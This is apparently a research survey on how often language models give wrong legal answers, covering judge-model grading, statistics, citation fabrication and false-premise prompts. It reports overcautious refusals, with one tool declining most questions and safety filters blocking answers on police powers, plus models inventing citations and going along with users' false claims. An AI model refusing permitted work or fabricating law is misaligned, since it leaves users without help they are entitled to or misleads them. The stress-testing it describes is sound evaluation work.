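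This is good evidence that a strong model with a detailed checklist can grade legal research about as consistently as attorneys do. It doesn't quite show that the model grades better than a lawyer, because the majority view of three people is a more stable benchmark than one colleague's view. On whole answers, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the attorneys, at 86.7% against 87.9%. Weaker models may not grade as consistently. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports substantial agreement between Korean lawyers and strong models, but only limited agreement for weaker open ones.

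Kappa can also mislead when almost every item gets the same label. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students graded GPT-5.4's analyses of human rights cases. The students agreed 97% of the time on whether a required step was present, but kappa was only 0.14 because almost every step was present. Two graders who marked steps "present" at random 98% of the time would agree on 96% of them, which leaves little room for graders to agree more often than chance predicts.

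The students also scored how thorough each step was, as did three judge models. The models agreed with one another far more than the students did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judge models are consistent but can't replace people. That may underrate the models, because the students' own scores barely agreed beyond chance, which makes their average a weak standard for comparison. But agreement among models doesn't prove that they are accurate. The four judge models in *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test on magistrate-level tasks, ranked the systems almost identically, but human magistrates might rank them differently.

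Legal text is hard for automated judges to grade, partly because a contradiction may depend on a single word, as in the Haringey housing case. The judges can also be too strict about incomplete answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on statutes, 10.8% of GPT-4o's answers were accepted by people but marked wrong by the judge, and the reverse happened for 0.9%. GPT-4o's accuracy was therefore 72% according to people and 62% according to the judge.

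A model used as a judge may also do worse on answers written by models, which are the ones researchers want it to grade. In *BenGER* (2026), a test on German law, GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test for replacing a human grader on solutions written by people, but failed it on solutions written by models. The group of reviewers was small, so this result is tentative.

Uneven errors can even create a difference between two equally vulnerable systems. Let a be the true attack success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge detects, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly reports as successes. On average,

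reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the judge detects 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. A study should therefore check its judge separately on each system it compares.

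### How much could be luck?

A small test gives an imprecise score even when every answer is graded correctly. The legal part of *AdversaRiskQA* has 50 basic and 50 advanced questions. A model that gets 47 of 50 right scores 94%, but it might have scored differently on another 50 questions of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests.

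The simplest formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a range of 87% to 101% here, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better near 0% and 100%:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

If a model handles 94% of 50 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 98%, so its true failure rate could be as high as one in six or as low as one in fifty. The uncertainty is greater for smaller categories. Das and colleagues' benchmark has only eight GDPR questions with a false premise, and a system that handled all eight correctly could still fail on almost a third of such questions.

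*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that small tests also make comparisons unreliable. When two models answer the same questions, the most useful evidence comes from the questions that only one of them passes. On Drozdov and colleagues' 413 questions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 42.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.0%. Opus 4.8 alone passed 52 questions and GPT-5.5 alone passed 39. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

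The same method works for attacks. In the invented test, 24 answers got worse and 4 got better. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 2 of every 10,000 tests, so luck is a poor explanation for the fall in accuracy.

Counting claims instead of answers doesn't solve the problem of small samples. The roughly 2,670 claims in the GPT-5 example came from only 149 answers, and because errors cluster, they carry less information than 2,670 independent claims would. A confidence interval also doesn't account for a biased judge or for questions that differ from what real users ask.

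### Refusals, blanks and incomplete answers

Suppose a model under attack gives 70 right answers, 10 wrong ones, 15 refusals and 5 blanks. Its failure rate depends on how the researchers treat the refusals and blanks.

| Treatment | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count refusals and blanks as failures | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
| Count refusals as failures and drop blanks | 25 ÷ 95 | 26% |
| Drop both | 10 ÷ 80 | 12.5% |
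| Keep both in the total but not as failures | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |

Sharma and colleagues counted a refusal as a successful attack if the model had answered correctly before, although a refusal, justified or not, is different from a false statement of law. Refusals, hedges and claims of insufficient information appeared in between 23% and 56% of the successes, depending on the attack method, partly because several methods searched for wordings that would make the model reply "Unable to answer". Treating the success rates as rates of invented content would therefore overstate the danger.

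Das and colleagues' measures work the other way. A bare refusal generally makes no legal claim, so it counts as an answer without hallucinations.

Blank and cut-off outputs may come from a technical fault rather than a legal mistake. Szelestey and colleagues flagged them and ran a separate analysis without the affected questions for any model. This keeps the comparison fair because all the models are scored on the same questions. But if a model tends to break down on hard questions, removing them makes the test easier for all the models and hides a weakness that a user would notice.

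An answer that omits an exception to a legal rule is harder to classify, because everything in it may be true. It counts as a success when graded only for hallucinations, but as a failure when graded against a checklist that includes the exception.

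## How often are legal answers wrong when nobody is attacking?

Language models get some legal questions wrong even when the question is fair and the user doesn't challenge the answer. Published error rates range from about 1% of claims to about 90% of attempts at a task. Most of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers asked, what the model could look up, and what they counted as an error, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing those conditions.

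### The first measurements

Dahl and colleagues tested how much American case law the models of 2023 had memorised. They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts (trial, appeals and Supreme Court) and wrote 14 kinds of question about them. The easy ones asked whether a case exists, which court decided it or who wrote the opinion. Harder ones asked for a quotation, the case's central holding or the year the Supreme Court overruled it. Four models answered more than 200,000 questions each, with no documents to consult.

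For nine of the 14 kinds of question, the researchers could look up the right answer in existing databases. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of those questions and Llama 2 on 88%. The other five kinds, such as questions about a case's central holding, had no answer key, so the researchers asked each question twice, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but this method misses mistakes that the model repeats, so it gives only a minimum hallucination rate.

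When the researchers asked whether one Supreme Court decision agreed with another, the models were wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

The rates are so high partly because the questions covered a random sample of cases, most of which few people ask about. A lawyer who needs a citation can also look it up. So although the 58% is a fair measure of GPT-4's memory for case law, it is a poor estimate of how often the model gave bad advice.

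Legal publishers promised that retrieval would fix the problem. In February 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's parent company, said it reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's research tool "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested such claims that spring with 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, 70 concerned the law of a particular place or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a mistaken premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they could not choose questions to suit the results, and they graded every answer by hand. A separate grader regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

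An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as support. It counted as incomplete if it was a refusal, did not address the question, or gave no citation for a true claim. To count as accurate, an answer had to be correct and supported by its sources.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
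| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated more often than any of these tools, so retrieval helped, but it did not bring the rate near zero. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, did not completely answer most questions. It was wrong on about half of the rest.

Some of the errors were serious. According to one answer from Westlaw's tool, the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. The Court held the opposite. Another answer included the false claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do.

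### Are these figures out of date?

These figures describe products from the spring of 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested legal research tools in July 2025 and published the results that October. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* predicted that vendors would call even that shorter delay significant.

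The old figures are still in use, partly because no published test seems to have replaced them for the same products. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper from October on missing legal authority, still cites both the 17% to 33% range and the 58%. The Vals AI results don't include the market leaders. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results published. The results cover three smaller legal products and ChatGPT, all of which were more accurate than human lawyers, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). That supports the vendors' argument that the tools have improved. But companies that expect a poor score have reason to stay out, so the results may make the industry's tools look more accurate than they are.

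Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models fabricate fewer citations. They gave 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models dating from late 2023 to late 2025, each of which had once been the default for free users. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found fake citations. Early GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their case citations. A GPT-4o model from mid-2024 fabricated only 1.23%, but GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57%. If these last two models were equally likely to fabricate citations, a gap this large would occur in about one in a thousand tests.

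The difference matters more for a whole document than for a single citation. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one fake at the GPT-4o rate, and a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Errors tend to cluster, so the real chances are probably somewhat lower. But these figures leave out real cases cited for something they never decided, because Liu and colleagues counted only cases that do not exist or whose name and number do not match.

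The finding shows that a new model doesn't necessarily fabricate less than the one before it, although GPT-5.1's rate is still about a quarter of GPT-3.5's. The finding covers only one company's models and one kind of error.

A broader test suggests improvement. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) took most of its legal questions from the set that Magesh and colleagues had used. It turned each one into a conversation of three questions, with another model writing the user's follow-ups. The tested model had to cite a source for its factual claims. A checking program then selected up to five claims from each answer, looked for the cited sources, and marked a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it.

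| Model, without web search | Share of legal claims hallucinated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% |

Larger and newer models did better, and so did GPT-5.2 when it reasoned before answering. But more reasoning did not always help. GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The researchers suggest this is because models that reason more also write longer answers with more claims.

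These are rates per claim, so they look alarming beside the 33% of whole answers that Magesh and colleagues found for Westlaw's tool. They are high partly because a model in a conversation sees its own earlier answers and may build on a mistake in them. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers turned up again later. The rates are also uncertain because the researchers compared the checking program with human graders on questions about scientific papers, not law. There it agreed with people on 87.9% of judgments about whether a source supported a claim.

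### When the model has the law in front of it

A regulation or a civil code is much shorter than all of American case law. Das and colleagues built eight RAG systems that each searched a single body of law, pairing two search methods with four models. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while E5 compares meanings. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. The researchers then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions by an outside legal expert, half on each law. The table gives the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

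| System | GDPR | Civil code | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 41.1% | – | – |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 33.8% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 21.5% | 13.7% | – | – |
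| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |

On the main questions, error rates range from 8.3% to 48.3%. Across all eight systems, most of the faulty answers (397 of 654) contained exactly one hallucinated claim, which is hard to notice in an otherwise sound answer.

Das and colleagues call BM25 with GPT-5 the most robust system, but only the results on the main questions support this, not those on the expert's questions. On the civil code, its rate of faulty answers rose from 8.3% on the main questions to 33.8% on the expert's, the same rate as a small Llama model with E5. GPT-4 gave fewer faulty answers than GPT-5 in every pairing on the expert's questions, sometimes far fewer. With BM25 on the civil code, GPT-4 gave 7 faulty answers out of 71 and GPT-5 gave 24.

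GPT-5 may simply have written more. In that pairing it averaged 4.9 claims per answer against GPT-4's 2.7, and an unsupported extra claim can still be true. When Das and colleagues counted only contradicted claims, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 in three of the four comparisons and tied in the other. This result isn't reassuring, because the checking program had missed most of the contradictions that a legal expert found in the earlier benchmark.

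The kind of user also mattered, but its effect varied by model. With BM25 on the civil code, 26.2% of Llama's answers to questions from a legal expert's perspective were faulty, compared with 80.0% of its answers to a citizen's questions. GPT-5 gave faulty answers more often to the expert's questions (11.7%) than to the citizen's (2.9%). The citizen's questions mostly ask for facts, such as the age at which a child can consent to the use of personal data. These should be easy for a strong model to answer when it is given the right article.

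### Harder tests: citations from memory and agents

Some studies are designed to find the point at which models fail, and their figures are easy to misread as everyday error rates. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) described the legal problem in each of 1,000 real American judgments to 21 models and asked them to name, without searching, the authorities the court had cited. The score combines the share of the model's citations that match the court's with the share of the court's citations that the model found. If the court cited ten cases and the model lists ten, one of which matches, the model scores 10 out of 100.

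The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8. No lawyer could do this from memory either. The low scores are a strong argument against asking a model for citations without a search tool, but they don't mean that 93% of its citations are fake, because a real, relevant case counts as a miss if the court didn't cite it.

The paper's "misleading answer rate" exceeded 94% for 20 of the 21 models, but it covers only answers that had already scored poorly. It measures how often a failing model named a specific case instead of admitting that it didn't know. Telling the models to abstain when unsure made them do this less often but did not make their citations more accurate.

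GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and one result suggests a problem with its grading. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) scored 53.4 at naming the case behind an anonymised story, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.6, even though the smaller model is unlikely to know more case law.

Agents are models that work through a task in several steps and use tools such as a search engine. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 18 agent systems on 3,414 tasks in Chinese law. Every system, including those running on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, hallucinated at least once in 89% or more of its attempts.

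The choice of tasks pushed this figure up. Just over half of the tasks have a fixed answer, and the researchers kept these only if six other models failed them on all 24 attempts, four per model. The rest are open-ended tasks, such as analysing a case, and were not filtered this way. The agents still made legal errors in nearly every case analysis, probably because the definition of an error was broad. The judge model checked every step of the agent's work for 27 kinds of fault, including a missing exception or an omitted fact.

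Their most useful finding is that, on the questions with a fixed answer, 68% of the correct answers came with at least one legal error in the reasoning or the sources. Even the best system, which used GPT-5.4, made such errors in 61% of its correct answers. These errors may not matter to someone who needs only a yes or no, but a lawyer who has to give a court reasons would have to redo the work. A test that marks only final answers would not reveal them.

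### Why do the rates differ so much?

Two of these studies tested GPT-5, and both report the share of its claims that were hallucinated. Das and colleagues found between 1.2% and 5.6% on their main questions, while Fan and colleagues found 52.8%.

The two GPT-5 tests differed in several ways. In the first, GPT-5 was given passages from a single law, and an answer passed if it agreed with either a retrieved passage or a reference answer. In the second, GPT-5 had to draw on all of American law from memory and also name a real source that supported the claim. Nobody can tell from these two numbers how much each difference contributed, but other comparisons change one condition at a time.

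The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations of numbered legal provisions by 15 models. It found that 1.6% pointed to a provision that does not exist, and another 45.2% were misgrounded, meaning they pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim. The error rate is therefore 1.6% if only invented provisions count, but 46.8% if misgrounded citations count too. A three-person legal team checked the citations in a sample of the answers and agreed with the judge model's verdict in 91% of cases. The gap between the two rates is also the best reason to treat the 6.57% for GPT-5.1 as a minimum.

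The choice of model matters almost as much. On the same Colombian questions, 90.3% of GPT-5.4's citations were correct, compared with 23.1% for Nemotron 49B, an open model. An average over many models can therefore be far from the result for any one of them.

Web search doesn't always make legal answers more accurate. Fan and colleagues tested two models on the same legal questions with and without it. Search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's error rate from 44.8% to 33.0%, but the rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. This may be because search helps models find real sources more than it helps them report those sources accurately. On scientific questions, search cut GPT-5.2's wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still went beyond what the source said.

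Error rates vary with the type of task, even within one test. The agents that Zhou and colleagues studied made legal errors in 82% of their attempts at legal knowledge questions and in nearly all of their case analyses.

For these reasons, none of these rates can stand in for the unattacked control that a study of misleading prompts needs.

### The newest models

No published study appears to have measured how often the models released in the second half of 2026 hallucinate on legal questions. One of the two leaderboards that come closest is Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), which covers legal reasoning. Its top three models in October, Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, each got between 88% and 89% of answers correct. But Magesh and colleagues point out that most LegalBench tasks supply the text to analyse, so a high score is weak evidence of whether a model would invent an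 authority.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated in November, tests agents on producing legal work from a set of files, without internet access. Gemini 4 Argon came first, meeting 96.3% of the criteria but passing only 27.1% of the tasks, because a single missed criterion fails the task. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria and passed 16.3% of the tasks. It is unknown how many of the missed criteria came from hallucinations, since the criteria also cover matters such as tracked changes in a Word document.

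The most recent figures for ordinary questions come from a study about the US midterm elections. Voter registration and deadlines are matters of law, and the rules differ by state. The consultancy Dewey Square Group conducted the study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, putting real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search products. McQue (2026) reported on it for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

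In October, 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or skipping a required step. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have lost the chance to register.

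Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the ordinary website.

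## What happens when the question contains a false statement of law?

Das and colleagues asked their RAG systems how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems implicitly accepted the premise and based their answers on it.

### Why a false premise works

The user has asked how the registry works, not whether it exists. The obvious way to help is to describe a procedure, but doing so implies that the registry exists. To answer correctly, a model has to check a claim it wasn't asked to check, and then decline to give the explanation the user wanted.

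A model should usually accept what a question assumes. A tenant who asks how long a landlord has to return a deposit, for example, assumes that the landlord must return it. A model that stopped to examine every such assumption would be tiresome to use and would find nothing wrong most of the time.

Dahl and colleagues describe a conflict between being faithful to the prompt and being faithful to the facts. A model can't do both when the prompt is false, so developers have to decide how sceptical it should be. They suggest that putting the facts first might be best for people without a lawyer, but that the balance might be different for experienced lawyers, who are less likely to be misled. They also point out that people researching an unfamiliar subject are often unsure of the question as well as the answer, and may not know that their question contains a mistake.

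Looking up the law helps less than one might expect, because statutes rarely list the duties they don't impose. No passage in the GDPR states that there is no public registry. A search may well find Article 49 instead, which requires organisations that use a narrow exception for sending data abroad to document their assessment and safeguards in their own records. This passage shares much of the question's vocabulary, so it can look like confirmation. The model has to distinguish an organisation's own records from a public registry, and then infer from the absence of any other rule that the registry doesn't exist.

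### Early tests, and a model that objected to everything

Dahl and colleagues tested how much case law the models of 2023 had memorised, and two sets of their questions contained false premises. One set asked about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented. The other asked for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a decision it has never overruled. Each set covered 1,000 cases. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if the model supplied the dissent or the year.

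| Model | Invented dissent, Supreme Court | Invented dissent, appeals courts | Invented overruling, Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 84.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8% | 40.8% | 82.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% |

PaLM 2 accepted almost every false premise. GPT-4 hallucinated least of the four models on ordinary questions but was about twice as likely as GPT-3.5 to describe a dissent that didn't exist, so a model that knows more law isn't necessarily more likely to question what the user says.

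Llama 2 has by far the best scores because it often rejected the question about a dissent by wrongly stating that the case or the judge did not exist. When the researchers asked whether real Supreme Court cases existed, Llama 2 got 30% of them wrong.

A model that objects to everything will pass any test made up only of false premises. A better test would also include true statements worded the same way and count how often the model wrongly objects to them.

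### One hundred false statements of law

Szelestey and colleagues published a test of newer models in January 2026. Its legal part has 50 basic and 50 advanced questions, based on accepted answers from Law Stack Exchange, a website where people discuss legal questions. GPT-5 picked out statements of law from these answers and shortened them, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. The basic statements cover general principles, such as what makes a contract valid. The advanced ones cover more specialised rules, such as the one that American courts generally do not admit statements made during settlement negotiations as evidence.

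Each prompt begins with "As we know", gives a false version of the statement, and then asks a question. The researchers put these prompts to GPT-5, two open models from OpenAI (GPT-OSS) and three from the Chinese company Alibaba (Qwen3). GPT-5-mini judged the responses and passed any that called the statement false or clearly contradicted it. The researchers also graded a sample by hand, including 20 of the legal questions, and agreed with GPT-5-mini 90% to 95% of the time across law, health and finance.

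The table shows how often each model corrected the false statement. The "filtered" columns leave out every question on which any of the six models produced an invalid output, such as a blank.

| Model | Basic, all | Basic, filtered | Advanced, all | Advanced, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 90.6% | 92% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 74% | 100% | 68% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 78% | 84.4% | 82% | 92.9% |
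| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 68.8% | 76% | 89.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 62.5% | 68% | 78.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56% | 59.4% | 70% | 78.6% |

With all outputs included, GPT-5 is well ahead. Size alone doesn't explain this, since GPT-OSS-120B has about six times as many parameters as GPT-OSS-20B but did no better overall. GPT-5 may have had a small advantage because it generated the true statements behind the questions, so it had probably learned them. The researchers used a different model as the judge to reduce grading bias, but that doesn't remove this advantage.

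The test includes no true statements, so a model that called everything a misconception would also score well. The researchers also did not ask the models separately whether each false statement was true, so a model that let one pass may or may not have been able to recognize it as false.

### How 74% becomes 100%

Qwen3-Next-80B corrected 37 of the 50 basic statements (74%). Its other 13 outputs were invalid, so it corrected the false statement in every usable answer.

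The filtered analysis removes 18 of the 50 basic questions. Qwen3-Next-80B answered all 32 remaining questions correctly, and GPT-5 missed three. GPT-5 had no invalid outputs of its own, but its score fell from 94% to 90.6% because it had answered all 18 removed questions correctly. If the two models were equally good, there would be about a one in four chance that the same model answered correctly on all three questions where they differed.

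The 100% is better evidence of what Qwen3-Next-80B can recognise, but a user would get results closer to the 74%. Some of the invalid outputs were worse than a blank. For example, when a prompt stated that parents may emancipate a child (end their legal responsibility for the child) to avoid paying support, Qwen3-Next-80B returned the prompt word for word, including the false statement.

Many of the invalid outputs in law came from prompts about police powers, criminal liability and rights during detention. Szelestey and colleagues suspect that safety mechanisms stopped the models from answering. If so, a safeguard against harmful legal advice also kept them from correcting false statements on subjects where a mistake can have serious consequences.

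In nearly all of their failures, the GPT-OSS models gave a usable answer but didn't correct the false statement. Only four of their 200 legal answers were invalid, too few to explain their low scores.

### Why were the basic questions harder?

The six models together corrected 210 of 300 false statements in the basic set and 228 of 300 in the advanced set. One would expect better results on the basic set, because basic principles appear more often in training text. Szelestey and colleagues suggest that the advanced questions give more context, which may prompt a model to reason more carefully. They also suggest that the training text contains popular myths about the law. These would affect the basic questions most, because few popular myths concern topics like the admissibility of settlement talks.

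Both explanations are plausible, but the difference is small for a test with 50 questions at each level. GPT-5 and Qwen3-Next-80B did slightly better on the basic questions when all outputs were counted. The gap is wider in the filtered results, 77.6% against 88.1%, but these cover only 32 basic and 28 advanced questions.

The wording of the questions may also have contributed, because the false statement in some of them has little to do with what the user asks.

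### Is ignoring a false statement the same as believing it?

One basic prompt states that police may demand identification from anyone at any time without a reason, then asks who authorises a search warrant. The usual answer, a judge or magistrate, is correct whatever the rules on identification are. But a model that gives only this answer fails, because the reader would still believe the statement about the police. Five of the six models failed this question, including GPT-5, which failed three prompts in the basic set. The prompt also doesn't name a country, although the rules on identity checks differ from place to place.

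In one advanced prompt, the user states that city governments are immune from all liability for injuries caused by neglected roads, then asks when someone can sue a public works department for failing to make repairs. All six models passed, but any correct answer contradicts the statement, so a model can pass without detecting the user's error.

The score therefore depends partly on how closely the false statement relates to the question. Other factors matter too, because all six models also corrected the false claim that people have no right to remain silent or ask for a lawyer, even though the question was about how long a traffic stop can last. Perhaps they corrected it because it was so obviously wrong.

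Szelestey and colleagues worsened the models' performance by telling them to be brief and give only essential information, which discourages corrections that the question doesn't ask for. Responses under 200 characters tended to score lower than those of 400 to 800 characters, though response length also depends on the question.

The strict grading is still defensible. Someone who believes police can demand identification without a reason may act on that belief at the next encounter, and a good adviser would correct it in a sentence. But a failure in this test means the model did not correct the user, and the scores don't show how often a model repeated the false statement or relied on it. Calling every failure a successful attack, as the researchers do, makes the models sound more easily misled than the evidence shows.

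A second experiment supports this reading. Szelestey and colleagues had Qwen3-30B answer the questions with and without the false statement. A program split the answers into separate facts and checked each one with a web search. On the legal questions, the answers averaged 7.4 correct facts out of about 8.4 with the false statement, and 6.4 out of about 7.3 without it. About 88% of the facts were correct in both cases, so the false statement made the answers longer but no less accurate.

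Some of the extra facts were probably part of the correction, and corrections can contain errors. One prompt included the false claim that recording a conversation is illegal in every state, even with consent, followed by a question about when police need a warrant for a phone's GPS data. Qwen3-30B correctly rejected the claim, but two of the nine facts in its answer failed the check. When the claim was left out of the prompt, all nine facts in the answer passed.

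The experiment covered only one model, and this kind of check applies only to what an answer states. For example, "A judge authorises search warrants" accurately answers the question about warrants but does not correct the user's mistake.

### Does it matter how sure the user sounds?

The phrase "As we know" comes from an earlier experiment by Sakib and colleagues (2025), summarised by Szelestey and colleagues, that varied how confident the user sounded. False statements misled models more often after "As we know" than after "I think" or "I guess", and were most effective when the underlying information was ambiguous.

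Those results come from small open models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, and the experiment was not specifically about law. Szelestey and colleagues used only the confident wording, so their test can't show whether the effect exists in GPT-5 or on legal questions. If it does, it will mostly harm people who don't know they are mistaken, because they have no reason to write "I think".

A user can avoid the problem by asking whether the assumption is true. For example, they can ask "Does the GDPR require a public registry?" instead of "How does the GDPR require a public registry?", which assumes that it does. This doesn't help if the model lacks the relevant knowledge or if the user doesn't know they are making an assumption.

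### When the system can look up the law

In their 2024 test of commercial research tools, Magesh and colleagues found that the tools were more accurate on false-premise questions than on any other kind. For ten of the 22 false-premise questions, the researchers reversed a real court's holding and asked for a case from the same jurisdiction that supported the reversed version. One asked for a Colorado case holding that people who represent themselves can be awarded attorney's fees. Other questions were absurd, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

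Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the user. When asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process rights, Lexis+ AI explained that intentional interference can do so but negligence can't, and cited cases for both points. It also corrected a false premise in a question from another category, about the time limit for certain claims under the False Claims Act, by pointing out that Congress had since changed the statute. The researchers judged that going along with the user contributed to no more than 6% of any commercial tool's hallucinations.

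These results are encouraging, but the questions were easier than the one about the GDPR registry. If a Colorado court has ruled against such fees, a search can find the ruling, and the tool only has to report it. The grading was also more lenient, because for false-premise questions alone, a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources. Ask Practical Law AI seldom hallucinated on these questions, but it refused to answer the great majority of them. In a trial before the main test, it accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the same-sex marriage case and added more false information about the case.

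Das and colleagues tested false premises with newer models and two bodies of law. Their benchmark has only 13 such questions, 8 on the GDPR and 5 on Luxembourg's civil code. An outside legal expert wrote their second set, which has many more such questions, including 26 on the GDPR. The table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim and includes the expert's general research questions for comparison.

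| System | Benchmark, GDPR false premise | Benchmark, civil code false premise | Expert, GDPR general | Expert, GDPR false premise | Expert, civil code general | Expert, civil code false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 12.5% | 80.0% | 34.4% | 53.9% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 25.0% | 40.0% | 21.9% | 23.1% | 11.5% | 9.7% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.6% | 30.8% | 30.8% | 32.3% |
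| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.0% | 28.1% | 30.8% | 19.2% | 54.8% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 25.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 11.5% | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 12.5% | 20.0% | 15.6% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 38.7% |

The benchmark samples are too small to rank the systems. On the GDPR, Llama's 12.5% and 62.5% are one and five faulty answers out of eight. GPT-5 with BM25 had no hallucinated claims in its 13 answers, but a system that hallucinates in about 23% of answers could plausibly have done the same.

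On the expert's questions about the GDPR, the same system gave faulty answers to 30.8% of those with a false premise and 15.6% of the general ones. If both kinds were equally hard for it, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five. More convincingly, all six systems did worse on false-premise questions than on general ones about the GDPR, and four of the six did so on the civil code. But all the systems answered the same questions, so a few unusually difficult ones could have affected every result.

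Das and colleagues conclude that many systems accept incorrect assumptions instead of rejecting them. Their rates of faulty answers are only indirect evidence for this, because the researchers count an answer as faulty if any claim in it lacks support. A system could correctly reply that the GDPR has no public registry and still be marked faulty for adding an unsupported remark about what organisations must do instead. An answer that ignored the false premise would not be counted as faulty if all its claims were supported.

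### How well does GPT-5 handle false premises?

In both recent studies, GPT-5 handled false premises better than small open models did. It corrected far more false statements than GPT-OSS-20B, and it gave fewer faulty answers than Llama in all four comparisons on the expert's questions. It also seems to do better than the 2023 models, though the tests are too different to measure the improvement.

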